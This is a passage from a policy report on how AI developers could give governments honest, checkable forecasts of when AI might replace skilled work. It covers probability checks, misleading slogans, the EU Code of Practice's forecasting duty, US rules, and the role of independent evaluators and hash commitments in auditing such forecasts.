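An official can check part 4 with a calculator. The three possible figures for 2028, weighted by their chances, are 13.5%, 14% and 2.5%, and their sum must equal the current forecast of 30%, as it does here. If the company expected the July test to raise its forecast on average, it would already have reason to raise it. A company can say that a good result would raise its figure a lot and a bad one would barely lower it, but only if it thinks the good result is unlikely. For example, a 5% chance of rising to 80% and a 95% chance of falling to about 27% average about 30%. If there are only two possible results and they are equally likely,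 the rise and the fall must be the same size.

The briefing also helps officials plan. A retraining programme that takes three years to set up would open in January 2030, and there is a 45% chance the AI arrives first. Officials can also work out how their decision would change if the head of testing were right.

A test based on two-week projects leaves out jobs that depend on long relationships with clients or colleagues, so a system could pass it and still not replace a worker. Figures such as 12% also look more exact than such a forecast can be, so the range of staff opinion matters.

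#### The same forecast as a slogan

Example AI could tell a minister that "AI could replace skilled office workers as soon as this year" when it thinks there is a 12% chance that a system will be able to pass the test by December. That statement leaves out the 12% and equates passing the test with replacing workers, which could take many more years.

The opposite slogan, "AI that can do skilled office work is probably at least three years away," is just as true, because the same forecast gives a 55% chance that such AI will arrive after 2029. A company could use the first slogan with investors and the second with a regulator without changing its forecast or saying anything false.

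An official who hears only the slogan also can't use the July test to update the forecast. If the model scored 41%, an official with the full briefing would know that the chance for 2028 had dropped from 30% to 10%, and could move money to something more urgent. The score would mean nothing to an official who had only the slogan, and the company could repeat the slogan the following January with a different date.

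Officials need something short enough to remember. "We put the chance at 30% by the end of 2028, and our staff disagree" is as short as either slogan, and it includes the number that the company most needs officials to remember if the forecast turns out wrong.

### Does any rule require a forecast?

The safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains the nearest thing to a standing duty. The European Commission released the Code on 10 July 2025. It is voluntary and helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The safety chapter covers only the most advanced models. Its drafters assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to its obligations, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

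Under the chapter, a company divides each serious risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control, into tiers, which it defines mainly by what a model can do. In its safety framework, it then states when it reasonably expects to have a model beyond the highest tier any of its models has reached. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on forecasts made with other companies, but it must explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

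A company's forecast of when its models will reach its risk tiers covers several parts of a candid briefing, including a measurable ability, a date, reasons and doubts. But each company defines its own tiers and forecasts only its own models. It can give a range such as "2027 to 2029" without saying how likely the date is to fall within it. The tiers also measure danger rather than economic effect, so an estimate for cyberattacks is of little use to a labour ministry.

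The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign the Code. Signatories send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. They have to publish a summary only if that is needed to deal with the risks, and they can remove commercial secrets from it. A company can therefore comply without publishing any dates, and outsiders have no common set of estimates to compare or score.

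The Commission has been working on making the estimates more useful. According to dig.watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks*, it discussed structured forecasting methods at the third meeting of its taskforce of signatories and considered combining companies' forecasts into a picture of the whole industry. This would protect individual companies' secrets, but the combined forecast would depend on how the companies' chances are related. Suppose five companies each see a 20% chance of passing a tier next year. If their chances are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them does. If all five depend on the same breakthrough, the chance is only 20%. To combine the forecasts, the Commission would therefore need to ask what they have in common.

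US rules require AI developers to disclose safety information but not timeline forecasts. California and New York already make developers publish safety frameworks and reports on their models' abilities and risks, as Amodei notes in his June proposals. He proposes adding regular risk reports and reviews by independent evaluators, but not timeline forecasts. Published summaries of the three major proposals before Congress describe evaluations, approvals and powers to block models, and mention no duty to forecast. Congress has ordered the Pentagon's committee on advanced AI to analyse the path to AGI, but that duty falls on officials, not developers.

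The White House reached its own agreement with the industry in September 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord that Trump called "morally binding". Basu reports that it calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", with outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and that it refers only vaguely to future laws. Basu doesn't mention any promise to tell the government when more powerful systems might arrive.

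### Who could check a briefing?

Outsiders can already check whether the test results behind a forecast for 2030 are real, whether the calculations are consistent and whether the company believes what it is telling officials, even though nobody can check until 2030 whether the forecast is right.

Evaluators working inside the companies are in the best position to do this. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station in banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential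 information and ask for delays.

These evaluators could rerun a test cited in a briefing to see whether the company chose its best result out of many. They could also compare the company's forecast with its internal plans to check what it believes. If a company tells officials there is a 30% chance of transformative AI by 2028 but orders chips and hires staff as though the chance were 80%, it should explain the difference. The evaluators could also run the staff poll themselves, so that employees would not have to give an unwelcome answer to their employer.

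METR's review of Anthropic's research speed shows how far disclosure can go at present. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than redacting without saying so, because readers at least know what is missing. But as Lorica points out, METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

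Evaluators also depend on the companies for access, which gives them a reason to avoid conflict with them. A law could protect that access and require companies to let evaluators check forecasts as well as safety tests. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it might notice if the two gave officials incompatible accounts of the same trend. But confidentiality terms could prevent it from telling either company or the public.

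Perplexity figures would also need outside checking. The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's essays name no outside verifier, while Kaplan's reply mentions evaluators inside the companies. An evaluator could keep a secret set of new text, run every company's base model on it, and report the loss per character instead of per token, so that results are comparable even between companies that tokenize text differently.

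Government specialists could check some of the same evidence, and independent forecasters could give their own probabilities for the same test. If the forecasters put the chance for 2028 at 10% and the company puts it at 30%, an official can ask what evidence explains the difference. It may be an internal result that the forecasters haven't seen, which an evaluator can then examine.

After the dates have passed, anyone who has the original wording can calculate a Brier score. This is harder with a private briefing, because the company could later misremember what it said. The company can prevent this by publishing a cryptographic hash of the document. The hash is a short code that reveals nothing about the contents but would change if anyone altered a single word. When the company releases the briefing years later, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text is the original. However,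 a company could publish hashes for several forecasts and later reveal only the most accurate, so an evaluator should keep a register of every briefing the company gives.
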